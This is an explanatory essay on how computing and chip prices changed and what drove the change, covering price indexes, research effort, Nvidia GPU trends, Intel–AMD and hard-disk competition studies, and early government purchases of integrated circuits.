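An economist collects the prices and speeds of many chips and finds the values of a, b and d that fit them best, with a separate d for each year. The change in d from one year to the next gives the change in price for a chip of the same speed, even if no single chip was on sale in both years. If the economist looks only at newly launched chips in the example, and price normally rises in proportion to speed (b = 1), d falls by about 0.4, which again corresponds to a price fall of one third.

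Estimates of how computer prices changed depend on which features the economist includes. Tuomi reports a comparison by Ariel Pakes in which some methods had PC prices rising in the late 1990s while others had them falling by more than 30% a year. Nordhaus complained that the US government's hedonic indexes for computers contained no direct measure of performance. The prices he calculated fell faster than those in other academic studies, and he thought an important reason was that computers now do much more than compute. In late 2005 the processor in an $809 Dell computer cost $218, and the rest of the price paid for parts such as the disk drive and the case. In his worked example, however, allowing for these extras changed the yearly fall only from 45% to 48%, so they can't explain most of the gap.

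Even a perfect index measures prices, which include profit. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and sells for $300. A year later the maker can produce an equally good chip for $70 and sells it for $140. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 53% but the cost by only 30%, because the maker's profit per chip has also fallen, from $200 to $70.

Prices can also collapse for reasons unrelated to technology. Tuomi quotes Moore's recollection of the slump of 1984 and 1985, when chip makers had built factories to meet their customers' forecasts but demand was only about a third of what was forecast. Prices crashed, and Intel cut a third of its workforce.

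### Fast price falls in the 1990s and a disputed slowdown

Chip prices fell unusually fast in the second half of the 1990s and more slowly after 2001. By the early 2010s, the official US index for chip prices was barely falling. Economists have disagreed about how much of this came from technology, profit margins and faulty measurement.

Shrinking margins explain part of the fast decline in prices. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, used detailed data on Intel, which dominated the microprocessor market, and found that its markup over cost had shrunk substantially. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that changes in both markups and costs contributed to the speed-up and the slowdown in price declines, and that the faster fall in costs in the mid-1990s probably reflected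 faster technical progress.

After 2001 costs fell more slowly, but Aizcorbe and colleagues found no matching slowdown in the technological progress that usually makes chips cheaper to produce. One possible explanation is that a factory running far below capacity after a slump has a higher cost per chip even when its technology keeps improving.

Shrinking profit margins can make prices fall faster for a few years, but not for decades, because sellers eventually have no profit left to give up. If competition cut Intel's margin in the 1990s, it sped up gains in price-performance only temporarily. To raise the long-run growth rate, competition would also have to make firms improve their designs or manufacturing faster.

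The later slowdown may have been largely a measurement error. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel noticed that the official index had flattened while microprocessor performance was still improving quickly. Around the same time, after 2006, Intel began to keep each chip's price roughly constant for as long as it sold the chip, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. The official index used the matched-model method, so it missed the improvement, as in the example where the old chip stayed at $300.

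Byrne and colleagues built an alternative index from the chips' measured performance and found that quality-adjusted prices had continued to fall rapidly. The correction matters for the whole industry because microprocessors made up about half of US chip production, according to the World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015).

Intel's new pricing may itself have been a sign of weak competition, since a strong rival could have undercut its older chips, but the price indexes alone are not enough to establish this.

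The economist Kenneth Flamm argued that the slowdown in chip price declines was real. He thought it had spread to computers, whose quality-adjusted prices also began to fall more slowly, and that it might help explain weak productivity growth in the United States. He attributed more of the slowdown to technology, and less to the price index, than Byrne and colleagues did.

More recent work suggests that progress did slow, but later than the official index implied. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, where customers rent computers over the internet. They found that the cost of computation fell rapidly until the mid-2010s and then more slowly, at a time when Intel was also progressing slowly. This fits the view that the official index was wrong in the 2000s, but it does not show whether Intel's trouble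 slowed the rest of the industry or whether everyone faced the same technical difficulty.

### The growing research effort behind Moore's law

Prices show the industry's results but not the research effort behind them. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured that effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up research spending by companies that contributed to Moore's law and divided it by the pay of highly skilled workers, which gives a rough count of the researchers the money could have hired.

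By that measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate stayed about the same, each researcher's contribution to it shrank by about 7% a year. At that pace, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep Moore's law going.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trend sustains itself. In Kurzweil's equations, the growth rate of computing per dollar rises in proportion to spending on computation. Research is only part of that spending, and transistor counts are only a proxy for price-performance. Even so, an 18-fold rise in research effort should have made growth much faster if knowledge built up as he assumed. Kurzweil was probably right that better computers help engineers design the next ones, but the difficulty of the remaining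 problems seems to have increased faster than the tools improved.

The finding also weakens Kelly's argument that steady progress comes from the physics of making things smaller. Progress was steady partly because companies kept adding researchers. If they had kept research at its 1971 level, progress would have slowed, but probably by much less than a factor of 18, because they would have reached the hardest problems later.

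Some of the decline in progress per researcher may have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. If three rivals each develop a similar manufacturing process, the industry pays for the research three times to get roughly one advance. Many researchers also worked on goals other than transistor count, such as reducing power use. Bloom and his co-authors' figure is therefore better evidence of what the industry spent than of the minimum it needed to spend.

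Either explanation for growth in computing power has to account for the rising cost of research. Competition can force each firm to keep spending so that it doesn't fall behind, but the money usually comes from growing sales. A large new group of buyers, such as AI developers, can provide that money even if the number of chip makers stays the same. If sales stopped growing, competition alone might not be enough to keep research effort doubling every decade.

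### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Most of these price studies concern the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, which do little of the computation in AI. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, all at the MIT group FutureTech, collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted exponential trends to the chips' theoretical top speeds.

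They measured speed separately for numbers stored in 16, 32 and 64 binary digits, or bits. More bits make a calculation more precise but take more circuitry and memory. AI models usually work well with 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64.

The speed of 16-bit calculation doubled every 1.43 years and that of 32-bit calculation every 1.67 years. The speed of 64-bit calculation doubled every 2.05 years among chips with many 64-bit circuits and every 3.79 years among chips with few. In Nvidia's best chips, 64-bit speed peaked in 2022 with the H100 and then declined. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe 64-bit circuits as a "lower-priority resource".

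The gap is good evidence that Nvidia increasingly designed these chips for AI buyers. Physical limits can't fully explain it, because in 2025 AMD's best data-centre GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit calculation and slightly faster at 16-bit. Nvidia could have kept more 64-bit circuits, but it used the space on the chip for other things.

Part of the gap comes from one-off changes, though. Nvidia's chips had no dedicated 16-bit hardware until 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds in place of 16-bit speeds for earlier chips. The two trends therefore start from the same point, and the 16-bit trend includes the extra gain from adding that hardware. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply grids of numbers at once, which is most of the computation in AI models. Moving from 16 bits to 8, or from 8 to 4, usually doubles the speed, but Nvidia can't keep halving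 the number of bits for long.

Nvidia designed its chips for AI buyers, but any company competing for profit would favour its biggest customers, so its progress isn't a result of targeted investment in the strict sense. The source of the money still affects which kind of computing improves. A laboratory running 64-bit climate simulations gained much less from the AI boom than a company training language models.

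Chip launch prices also rose by 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit calculation, doubling about every two years, and by 31.3% for 32-bit. It grew by only 4.9% a year for 64-bit calculation on chips with few 64-bit circuits. After ten years at these rates, a dollar would buy about 31 times as much 16-bit calculation but only 1.6 times as much 64-bit calculation on those chips.

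Even the 16-bit figure probably overstates what users gained, because a fast chip has to wait if its memory can't supply data quickly enough. The amount of memory per dollar grew by 9% a year, and the speed at which that memory could deliver data grew by 7.8%.

### What AI chip buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates a somewhat faster rate for the recent boom. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, while spending rose sharply, and then roughly doubled each year.

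Epoch AI and the MIT study by Del Sozzo and colleagues measure different things. The MIT study counts each Nvidia model once, at its launch price, however many Nvidia sold. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, so chips that sold more count for more. Epoch AI's data cover 24 chips, including ones from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

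Suppose an old chip gives 100 units of speed per dollar and a new one gives 200. A series that counts models shows a doubling as soon as the new chip comes out. A series weighted by spending rises more slowly. If buyers still spend 90% of their money on the old chip that quarter, the average dollar buys only 110 units. Once they spend 90% on the new chip, the average reaches 190. The weighted series can therefore keep rising for a year or more after engineers have finished the new chip.

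Something similar happened after 2023. During the flat period, buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and H200, and extra spending mainly bought more of the same chips. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, then grew to nearly 80% of spending in Epoch AI's data by the last quarter of 2025. The average also includes the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made to comply with US limits on exports to China. It gave buyers roughly a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, so both export rules and engineering affected the average.

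The two growth rates differ partly because Epoch AI adjusts for inflation and the MIT study doesn't. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's rate is 45% a year, fairly close to the MIT study's 40.8% for 16-bit calculation. Epoch AI also measures speed differently, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

Neither study shows that AI spending caused the improvement, but the flat period doesn't rule it out. Chips take years to design, so work on Blackwell probably started before most of the spending boom, and the money from 2023 and 2024 may mainly affect later chips. Nvidia might also have expected the demand and invested before it arrived. Twelve quarters of data, covering one major change of chip generation, are too few to choose between these possibilities.

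### Why trend lines can't identify the cause

A steady trend can hide large changes that offset each other. If the loss of a rival lowered price-performance growth by five percentage points a year while new AI spending raised it by five, the trend would continue as before, and someone who saw only the trend might conclude that neither mattered. This kind of offsetting happened with Moore's law, whose pace stayed about the same while the number of researchers grew 18-fold and each one contributed less to it.

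Sudden changes are more informative, but several possible causes usually change together. Around 1944, the war brought military money as computers became electronic. In the late 1990s, technology improved faster while Intel's margins shrank and the web created new demand for chips.

Price and performance series also include only the chips that companies built. They can't show what a stronger rival would have launched in 2012, or whether anyone would have paid for Blackwell chips if there had been no AI developers.

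## What happened when chip makers gained or lost rivals

Economists have tried to estimate how fast computing would have improved with more or fewer chip makers. The most detailed attempt concerns Intel and AMD, the two companies that dominated processors for personal computers. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) modeled their rivalry using data from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD from the model. They estimated that the rate of innovation would have been 4.2% higher without AMD, but that higher prices would have left buyers $12 billion a year worse off.

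### How the model of Intel and AMD works

In those years Intel and AMD sold about 95% of PC processors, and processor speeds doubled roughly every seven quarters. Intel usually had the faster chips, and its lead grew when it launched the Pentium. AMD caught up in 2000 with the Athlon, although it spent only about a quarter as much as Intel on research. The two companies licensed much of their technology to each other, which helped the company that was behind to catch up.

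Most customers already owned a computer, and 82% of the PCs sold in 2004 were replacements. In the model, buyers therefore compare each new chip with the one they have. A buyer's benefit from a new chip is:

benefit = γ × quality − α × price + brand + taste

Quality is the logarithm of the chip's speed in benchmark tests. γ is how much buyers care about speed, and α is how much they care about money. Brand is a general preference for one company over the other, and taste covers individual differences. Keeping the old chip costs nothing and, apart from taste, gives a benefit of γ times its quality. Buyers also look ahead, so someone who expects a much faster chip next quarter may wait.

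Goettler and Gordon estimate that a buyer would pay about $51 to use a 20% faster chip for four years, but that replacing a computer involved about $48 worth of trouble. A small improvement was therefore rarely enough to make people upgrade. They also estimate that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip than for an AMD chip of the same speed. Without this large brand effect, their model could not explain why AMD's share of sales never went above 22% while its chips were faster.

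Every quarter, each company chooses a price and a research budget based on the speed of both companies' chips and the age of the chips people already own. Someone who buys today probably won't buy again next quarter, so each company charges more than it would if it cared only about this quarter's profit. A monopolist has more reason to do this than a company with a rival, because a customer who waits will have to buy from it eventually.

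Research either makes a company's chip 20% faster in the next quarter or achieves nothing. If the company spends x million dollars, the chance of success is:

chance of success = ax / (1 + ax)

Intel's value of *a* was about 0.001. Spending $1 billion in a quarter gave it a 50% chance of success, and spending $2 billion raised the chance only to 67%. AMD got more from each dollar, with an *a* of 0.0019. In the model, *a* is also higher for a company that has fallen behind, because catching up is easier than improving on the world's fastest chip.

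Both companies were in the market for the whole period, so the data contain no example of Intel without AMD. Goettler and Gordon instead looked for values of seven unknown quantities, including γ, α and a, that made the model best match 15 features of the real market, such as average prices and research spending. For each set of values, they computed strategies that no company or buyer would want to change, given what the others were doing, and then simulated the industry with those strategies.

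To remove AMD, they kept the estimates for Intel and its customers and solved the model again with Intel as the only seller. They simulated this industry 10,000 times, for 300 quarters each, from its real starting point in 1993. The result describes a world in which AMD never existed, not one in which Intel bought it. They did the same for a market in which Intel competed with an exact copy of itself. They also considered a planner who set prices and research to maximize the combined benefit to buyers and companies.

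| | Intel and AMD | Intel and an identical rival | Intel alone | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 | $44 |
| Research spending per quarter | $0.83 billion | $0.65 billion | $1.67 billion | $6.67 billion |
| Chance that the fastest chip improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 50.1% | 62.4% | 86.9% |
| Yearly growth in top speed (calculated from the row above) | 55% | 44% | 58% | 88% |

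### Faster chips at higher prices

The 4.2% figure is the relative increase in Intel's chance of improvement each quarter, from 59.9% with AMD in the market to 62.4% without it. On its own, Intel still has to innovate to persuade people to replace their old chips, and it earns more from each one who does. With AMD in the market, Intel can also innovate to take AMD's customers, but competition reduces the profit on every sale. At the estimated values, the lower profit reduces innovation slightly more than the chance to take customers increases it. The gap is much larger when the rival is as strong as Intel, because the two then cut prices so far that research earns less.

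At the growth rates in the table, price-performance would still have been worse under the monopoly for about 23 years. Intel alone would have charged about 53% more for a chip, so a dollar would at first have bought about a third less speed. Buyers would also have bought 24% fewer chips each quarter and kept their old ones longer. In the simulations, the average upgrade made a buyer's computer 261% faster with AMD in the market and 410% faster without it.

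The monopolist spent twice as much on research as Intel and AMD did together but made only slightly more progress, partly because each extra dollar achieves less than the one before and partly because AMD was the more efficient researcher. The planner would have spent eight times as much as the two companies. In this model, a large increase in research money speeds up progress more than any change in the number of sellers, which supports the case for targeted investment. However, the planner's budget is far larger than any in the data, and a real industry might have run out of engineers before it could spend that much.

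Goettler and Gordon also looked at markets where AMD could reach only some buyers. AMD had accused Intel of shutting it out by rewarding PC makers that used only Intel processors, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. In the simulations, innovation peaked at 4.8% above the estimated rate when AMD was absent from half the market. Buyers did best when AMD was absent from 40%, because somewhat faster progress made up for somewhat higher prices. These gains were small and disappeared as the excluded share grew.

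### When a rival would have sped Intel up

Competition can also raise innovation in this model when buyers value speed highly and care little about price. A company with a slightly faster chip then wins many of its rival's customers and can charge them high prices. Having two companies also helps when their chips are equally fast, because a success by either one moves the industry forward. Goettler and Gordon's estimates for PC buyers were far from the values at which competition would have raised innovation.

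Market growth also affects how much research chip makers do. In the main version of the model, new buyers equal to 2.6% of the market arrive each quarter, which matches the growth of computer ownership among American households. If they arrived faster, a monopolist would do less research because it could keep selling its existing chip to newcomers, while two rivals would do more because they would have more customers to compete for. Goettler and Gordon wrote that faster growth in the processor market could reverse their main finding.

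How easily companies learn from each other has a less simple effect on innovation. At the estimated level of learning, a company that falls behind catches up so easily that being ahead is worth little. If laggards got only about 40% as much help catching up as estimated, two equal companies would innovate about 11% faster than a monopolist. But if laggards got no help at all, one company would eventually give up, and the other would then slow down too.

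These conditions make it risky to apply the 4.2% figure to AI chips. A company that buys thousands of additional accelerators to train a larger model is more like a buyer in the fast-growing market than a household replacing its PC. It may also care more about speed and less about price than the household does.

### What the model leaves out

Some online summaries give the opposite result for Intel and AMD. Goettler and Gordon later published a related model in *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly* (2014). According to a summary on Gordon's website, they found that AMD "substantially increased the pace of innovation by Intel", but the published article contains no such estimate. It analyses a hypothetical industry whose products don't last, so the industry has no upgrade cycle.

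The 2014 article is still useful because companies in its model can enter and leave the market, which they couldn't do in the 2011 model. Goettler and Gordon found that innovation first rises and then falls as rival products become more alike. At first, companies compete harder for customers who can easily switch. Once products are similar enough, the leader takes nearly the whole market, the others stop trying to catch up, and the leader innovates less. Innovation falls much less if a newcomer has some chance of matching the leader from the start. Lowering the cost of entry brought in more companies but barely changed the pace of innovation, partly because cheaper entry doesn't directly change the profit from a better product or the difficulty of developing it.

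The 2011 model has no such newcomers. When Intel is the only chip maker in the model, it competes only with the chips its customers already own. A real monopolist might improve its chips faster to keep challengers out, or more slowly if it felt safe for other reasons. Each company in the model also sells only one chip at a time, although Intel sold processors based on 20 different designs over the period. The model treats progress by the makers of manufacturing equipment as steady, so it can't show whether competition among chip makers affects that progress.

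The estimated difference of 4.2% is also small compared with the model's errors. Intel's best chip improved by an average of 0.557 steps of 20% each quarter, but the fitted model gives 0.597, which is about 7% too high. The model's price for AMD's chips is 22% too high. Such errors partly cancel out when two versions of the same model are compared, but they make it hard to be confident about such a small difference. The study is stronger evidence that AMD had little effect on the pace of innovation in those years than that AMD slowed Intel down.

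Twelve years is also a short time, and these were unusually good years for processors. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel found that technical progress probably sped up in the mid-1990s. A model fitted to a period of productive research may not apply when research is less productive.

### From a dozen hard-disk makers to three

Hard disks offer a test with more variation. Between 1996 and 2016, a dozen manufacturers became three, largely by buying each other. Igami and Uetake (2020) studied this consolidation in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. In a 2016 draft, they quote Reggie Murray, founder of the disk company Ministor, as saying that most of these mergers were meant to kill competitors, because "it's cheaper to buy them than to compete with them".

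Igami and Uetake first estimated how much storage people buy at each price. They then inferred each manufacturer's costs from its market share, assuming that companies with lower costs sell more. They counted a fall in a company's costs relative to the rest of the industry as an innovation. In their model, companies take turns in random order. On its turn, a company can invest in better production, offer to buy a rival, leave the industry or do nothing. It chooses by comparing the cost of each option with the profits it expects later. They also assumed that demand for hard disks ends in 2025.

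The incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of companies went from one to three, then levelled off. In an article for LSE's business blog, the two economists explain that a strong company doesn't care whether its thirteenth competitor survives. A weak company in a crowded market expects to leave soon, so it has little reason to invest. Innovation therefore doesn't keep rising with more competitors, but it doesn't clearly fall either, unlike in the inverted U that Aghion and colleagues found.

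Igami and Uetake then simulated the industry under different merger rules and reported the results in slides from 2019. American regulators have in practice blocked high-tech mergers once only three companies are left. Under this rule, the simulated industry produced 48.8 innovations over its life. Blocking mergers among the last six companies raised the total only to 50.5, and allowing every merger, including one that created a monopoly, lowered it to 45.5.

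The 7% drop without merger rules understates the effect of a monopoly, because the simulated industry still averaged 5.8 companies over its life, as most mergers came late. The prospect of a merger also encouraged some early investment, since a company might hope to dominate the market or sell itself at a good price. According to LSE's article, the later harm from weaker competition was much larger than this early benefit.

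The number of companies needed for innovation is less certain than the plateau suggests. In Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft, the best policy was to block mergers when five or fewer companies remained. In the published version, blocking them at three or fewer was about right, and stricter rules helped only slightly. In both versions, going down to two or one would do much more harm.

This clashes with the finding that Intel would have innovated slightly faster alone, probably mainly because the two studies treat buyers differently. Hard disks last for years too, but Igami and Uetake argue that people replace them when a new processor or operating system makes them want a new PC. A better disk therefore wouldn't win a monopolist many extra sales, while Intel could persuade people to upgrade by making a better processor. Goettler and Gordon's own results support this explanation. In a version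 of their model where the companies set prices without considering future sales, Intel and AMD together innovated slightly more than Intel alone.

The hard-disk study also measures progress more narrowly, by how well each company's production keeps up with Kryder's law, the disk industry's counterpart to Moore's law. Kryder's law holds that the amount of data on a given area of disk doubles about every 12 months. Igami and Uetake take this trend as given, so their results can't show whether it would have slowed with fewer competitors. Kelly's account of IBM, whose disks improved faster once smaller rivals appeared, suggests that it might have.

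### What the last disk mergers did

Three almost simultaneous deals in 2011 and 2012 reduced the number of disk makers from five to three. Seagate took over Samsung's disk business, Western Digital took over Hitachi's, and Toshiba acquired some Hitachi assets that regulators required Western Digital to give up. *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) compares what happened next with an estimate of what would have happened without the deals, based on patterns in the data that the mergers hadn't affected.

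Research spending rose after the mergers, while the number of patents fell. Seagate and Toshiba launched more new models, but Western Digital launched fewer despite spending more on research. Bennato and colleagues think that patenting fell mostly because the merged companies stopped duplicating each other's work and took out fewer patents just to block rivals. They also found that Seagate got more new products from its research, perhaps because its engineers and Samsung's worked well together.

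Bennato and colleagues suggest that regulation explains this difference. Western Digital had to run Hitachi's disk business separately for years, so it paid for the merger but could not combine the two research teams. This is plausible, but with only three companies it is hard to rule out other reasons, such as better management at Seagate.

These results fit Igami and Uetake's finding that three competitors are enough, and they are based on direct measures of innovation rather than costs inferred from market shares. They don't show what would happen if another of the three disappeared. The comparison is also uncertain, because hard disks sell in a single world market and there is no similar market without mergers to compare it with.

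### Intel's slow years and AMD's return

AMD became a much weaker competitor after the period that Goettler and Gordon studied. Its new 2011 processor design was disappointing, and it didn't seriously challenge Intel's fastest chips again until 2017, when it released its first processors based on the Zen design. Intel progressed slowly in the years before Zen. People often blame this on the lack of competition, but Intel also had serious trouble with manufacturing.

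The argument that weak competition held Intel back rests mainly on what Intel chose to sell. For about a decade, its best mainstream desktop processors had four cores, the parts of a processor that can each work on a separate task. AMD's first Zen desktop processors had up to eight. Before the end of 2017, Intel was selling a six-core mainstream processor made with an improved version of the same manufacturing process as its four-core chips. This suggests that Intel could have offered more cores earlier. But Intel must have started designing the six-core chip before Zen went on sale, so if AMD was the reason, Intel must have been reacting to a threat it saw coming.

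Manufacturing explains a different part of the slowdown. Intel had planned to move to its next process, which it called 10 nanometres, in about 2016, but it didn't make those chips in large numbers until 2019. If Intel had been holding the process back because it had no strong rival, it should have hurried when Zen arrived in 2017, but the delay lasted about two more years. Intel also had reason to want the new process even without a rival, since smaller transistors can make each chip cheaper to produce.

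The timing also points towards manufacturing. The slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found in the mid-2010s came several years after AMD weakened, but at about the time Intel's manufacturing problems began. This is only rough evidence, because their measure covers much more than Intel's processors, and because any drop in research during AMD's weak years might have taken time to show up in products.

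Goettler and Gordon's model doesn't explain these years well. It implies that, with AMD weak and few people buying their first PC, Intel should have innovated slightly faster than before. The model allows research to fail, but each failure lasts only a quarter, and the company has the same chance of success in the next. It therefore can't represent a manufacturing problem that blocks progress for years.

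AMD's return shows that having a rival also protects customers when one company runs into trouble. AMD had stopped making its own chips, and from 2019 TSMC manufactured its most advanced processors with a process that rivalled or surpassed the best Intel had in large-scale production. Customers could therefore buy better processors while Intel was still struggling. If Intel had been the only seller, everyone would have had to wait for it to solve its problems, however hard it was trying. Models that include only a company's incentive to innovate leave out this benefit.

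On balance, weak competition probably affected how many cores Intel offered and what it charged for them, while manufacturing failures did more to slow the underlying chip technology. The two causes may be connected, since Intel might have planned its next manufacturing process more carefully if it had faced stronger rivals. The timing of the delay doesn't establish that, though, and companies with strong competitors have manufacturing failures too.

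### The order to license Bell's patents

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T (known as the Bell System), invented the transistor in 1947. The US government accused Bell of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment, and Bell settled the case in 1956. Bell kept its monopoly but had to license all of its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of the settlement in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*.

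Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation, which means later inventions that build on an earlier one. They compared how many later inventions built on Bell's patents and on similar patents held by others, before and after 1956. This comparison should remove the effect of changes common to all inventors, such as a general rise in patenting. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated that the free licences increased the number of later inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%. Young and small companies were responsible for most of the increase.

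The increase lasted, but Watzinger and colleagues found it only outside telecommunications. In another version of the paper, Schnitzer, Watzinger and colleagues note that the settlement let Bell remain a telecommunications monopolist that made its own equipment. A small company could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone switch, but Bell, the largest potential customer, still bought from itself. Free access to technology seems to have helped only where new companies could also reach customers, as they could in other industries.

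This is good evidence that a monopolist's patents can hold back other inventors, but weaker evidence about the growth of computing power. The 17% refers to inventions that built on one company's patents, and many of those had little to do with computers. Bell had also been licensing the transistor to other companies for a fee since 1952, so the semiconductor industry would probably have grown without the order, though perhaps with fewer small companies.

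The order also applied only to patents that Bell already had, so it could not weaken Bell's reasons for making those inventions. If governments regularly forced successful companies to license their patents for free, companies would come to expect it and might do less research. The study therefore doesn't show that a permanent rule of free licensing would increase innovation.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

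In both the PC processor study and the hard-disk study, buyers do badly under a single seller, mainly because prices rise. Beyond about three companies, extra competitors seem to add little innovation. Going from a few companies to one lowers innovation in the hard-disk study but slightly raises it in the processor study.

The Bell study is consistent with Goettler and Gordon's result that easy copying makes a lead less valuable. In their model, companies do less research because they know in advance that rivals will benefit from it, whereas Bell's patents became free only after the research was finished. Making old inventions available while protecting new ones could therefore help newcomers without greatly weakening the incentive to invent.

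None of these estimates suggests that the number of chip makers explains most of the growth in computing power. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, top speeds grew by at least 44% a year whether Intel had an equal rival, a weak one or none. But the model assumes steady progress in manufacturing equipment, just as the hard-disk model assumes Kryder's law. If rivalry among equipment makers or public funding of their research caused that progress, neither model would show it.

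## Government and industry programmes that paid for chip progress

Governments and groups of chip makers have paid for some of the progress in chip manufacturing since the 1950s. It is hard to estimate what private companies would have done without this money.

### Missiles, spacecraft and the first integrated circuits

The US government did not pay for the invention of the transistor or the integrated circuit. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) finds no evidence that military demand led Bell Labs to invent the transistor, and notes that the telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the research. In the 1950s the armed forces spent heavily on making electronics smaller, mostly on designs that had no lasting use. The Navy's Project Tinkertoy cost about $5 million and automated the assembly of small circuits, but newer ways of making transistors had made it obsolete by the time it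 ended. The Army spent $26 million on another approach, and the Air Force pursued a third. The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working version in 1958 without government funding, though he knew that the military was interested.

The government mattered more as a customer. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided not to use integrated circuits in its System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's prototype guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that the first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, but that their low weight and power use were worth the price in aerospace. By 1965 Minuteman II was the largest single consumer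 of chips, according to JEDEC, an industry standards body.

The table combines sales figures from History of Computer Communications with average prices from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | US shipments of integrated circuits | Federal government's share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
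| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

From 1962 to 1965, federal agencies bought about 79% of the industry's output by value, and the average price fell by 83%. It fell by another 72% over the next three years, as private customers became the majority.

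These averages exaggerate how much any one chip got cheaper. Military chips cost more because they had to survive extreme temperatures and pass strict tests, so the average fell partly because ordinary versions made up a growing share of sales. But some individual prices did fall sharply. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many of the first components had cost more than $100, and that industrial buyers could now get a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. The magazine put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65%, perhaps because it didn't count civilian agencies such as NASA.

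Integrated circuits would probably have reached ordinary computers without Apollo or Minuteman. Chip makers already had a large private business in single transistors, since the government bought at most 48% of all semiconductors in any year from 1955 onwards. Computer makers also wanted circuits with fewer connections that could fail, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild was willing to sell below cost to win private customers. But few of those customers would have paid $50 for a chip in 1962, and without early sales the price would have fallen later. So the government probably brought the commercial market forward by a few years, although the sales figures can't show exactly how many.

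A later programme, VHSIC, gives a better idea of what companies would have done without government money. By 1973 the government bought only 6% of American semiconductors, and suppliers had lost interest in its special requirements. In 1979 the Defense Department began paying for the development of very fast military chips under VHSIC, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The chips met their first goal, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of the time. But Slomovic notes that companies outside the programme, including some that the department had dropped, were developing similar chips on more relaxed schedules. The department seems to have paid mainly to get the chips sooner and to add military features.

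### Moore's law as a shared target

Moore's law eventually gave companies a common goal without anyone having to pay for a programme. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it. In 1977 Noyce, by then at Intel, reprinted Moore's graph in popular articles. Moore had left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off the graph because none came close to the limit of what factories could make. Noyce didn't explain the gap, so his readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth.

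Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, thinks Moore was more deliberate and designed Moore's law as a tool to push innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat other companies. Intel could keep up the pace only if its suppliers developed the right materials and machines in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. The two accounts are compatible if the law became a more important tool after 1975.

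A shared target is useful because many companies contribute to each new generation of chips. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* points out that changing one manufacturing step usually requires changes to the steps before and after it. For example, a chip maker that wants to print narrower lines in three years needs a better lens from one supplier, a new light-sensitive coating from another and a more precise inspection machine from a third. If the coating is two years late, nobody will buy the lens until the coating is ready. Each supplier will therefore invest only if it expects the others to be ready on time, which is more likely when the whole industry accepts the same date.

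Mollick gives foreign competition much of the credit for keeping the industry on the schedule set by Moore's law. Around 1980, most American memory makers struggled to make chips that stored about 64,000 bits, partly because they were trying out techniques intended for the next generation. In earlier years, this would have delayed the whole generation, because only a few companies could make it. This time, Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost. Since the cost of a memory chip fell quickly as output grew, a company that arrived late had to compete with rivals that had already cut their prices. A company that tried to move too far ahead of Moore's law could therefore lose as badly as one that fell behind.

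This is good evidence for the importance of competition, but public money had helped create the competitors. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost, for joint research by Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. Mollick credits the programme with bringing them level with American technology. The companies also made more reliable chips, had a captive market at home and paid for most of the research themselves. They would probably have caught up without the subsidy, but perhaps not in time for that generation of chips.

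### Roadmaps and the self-fulfilling prophecy

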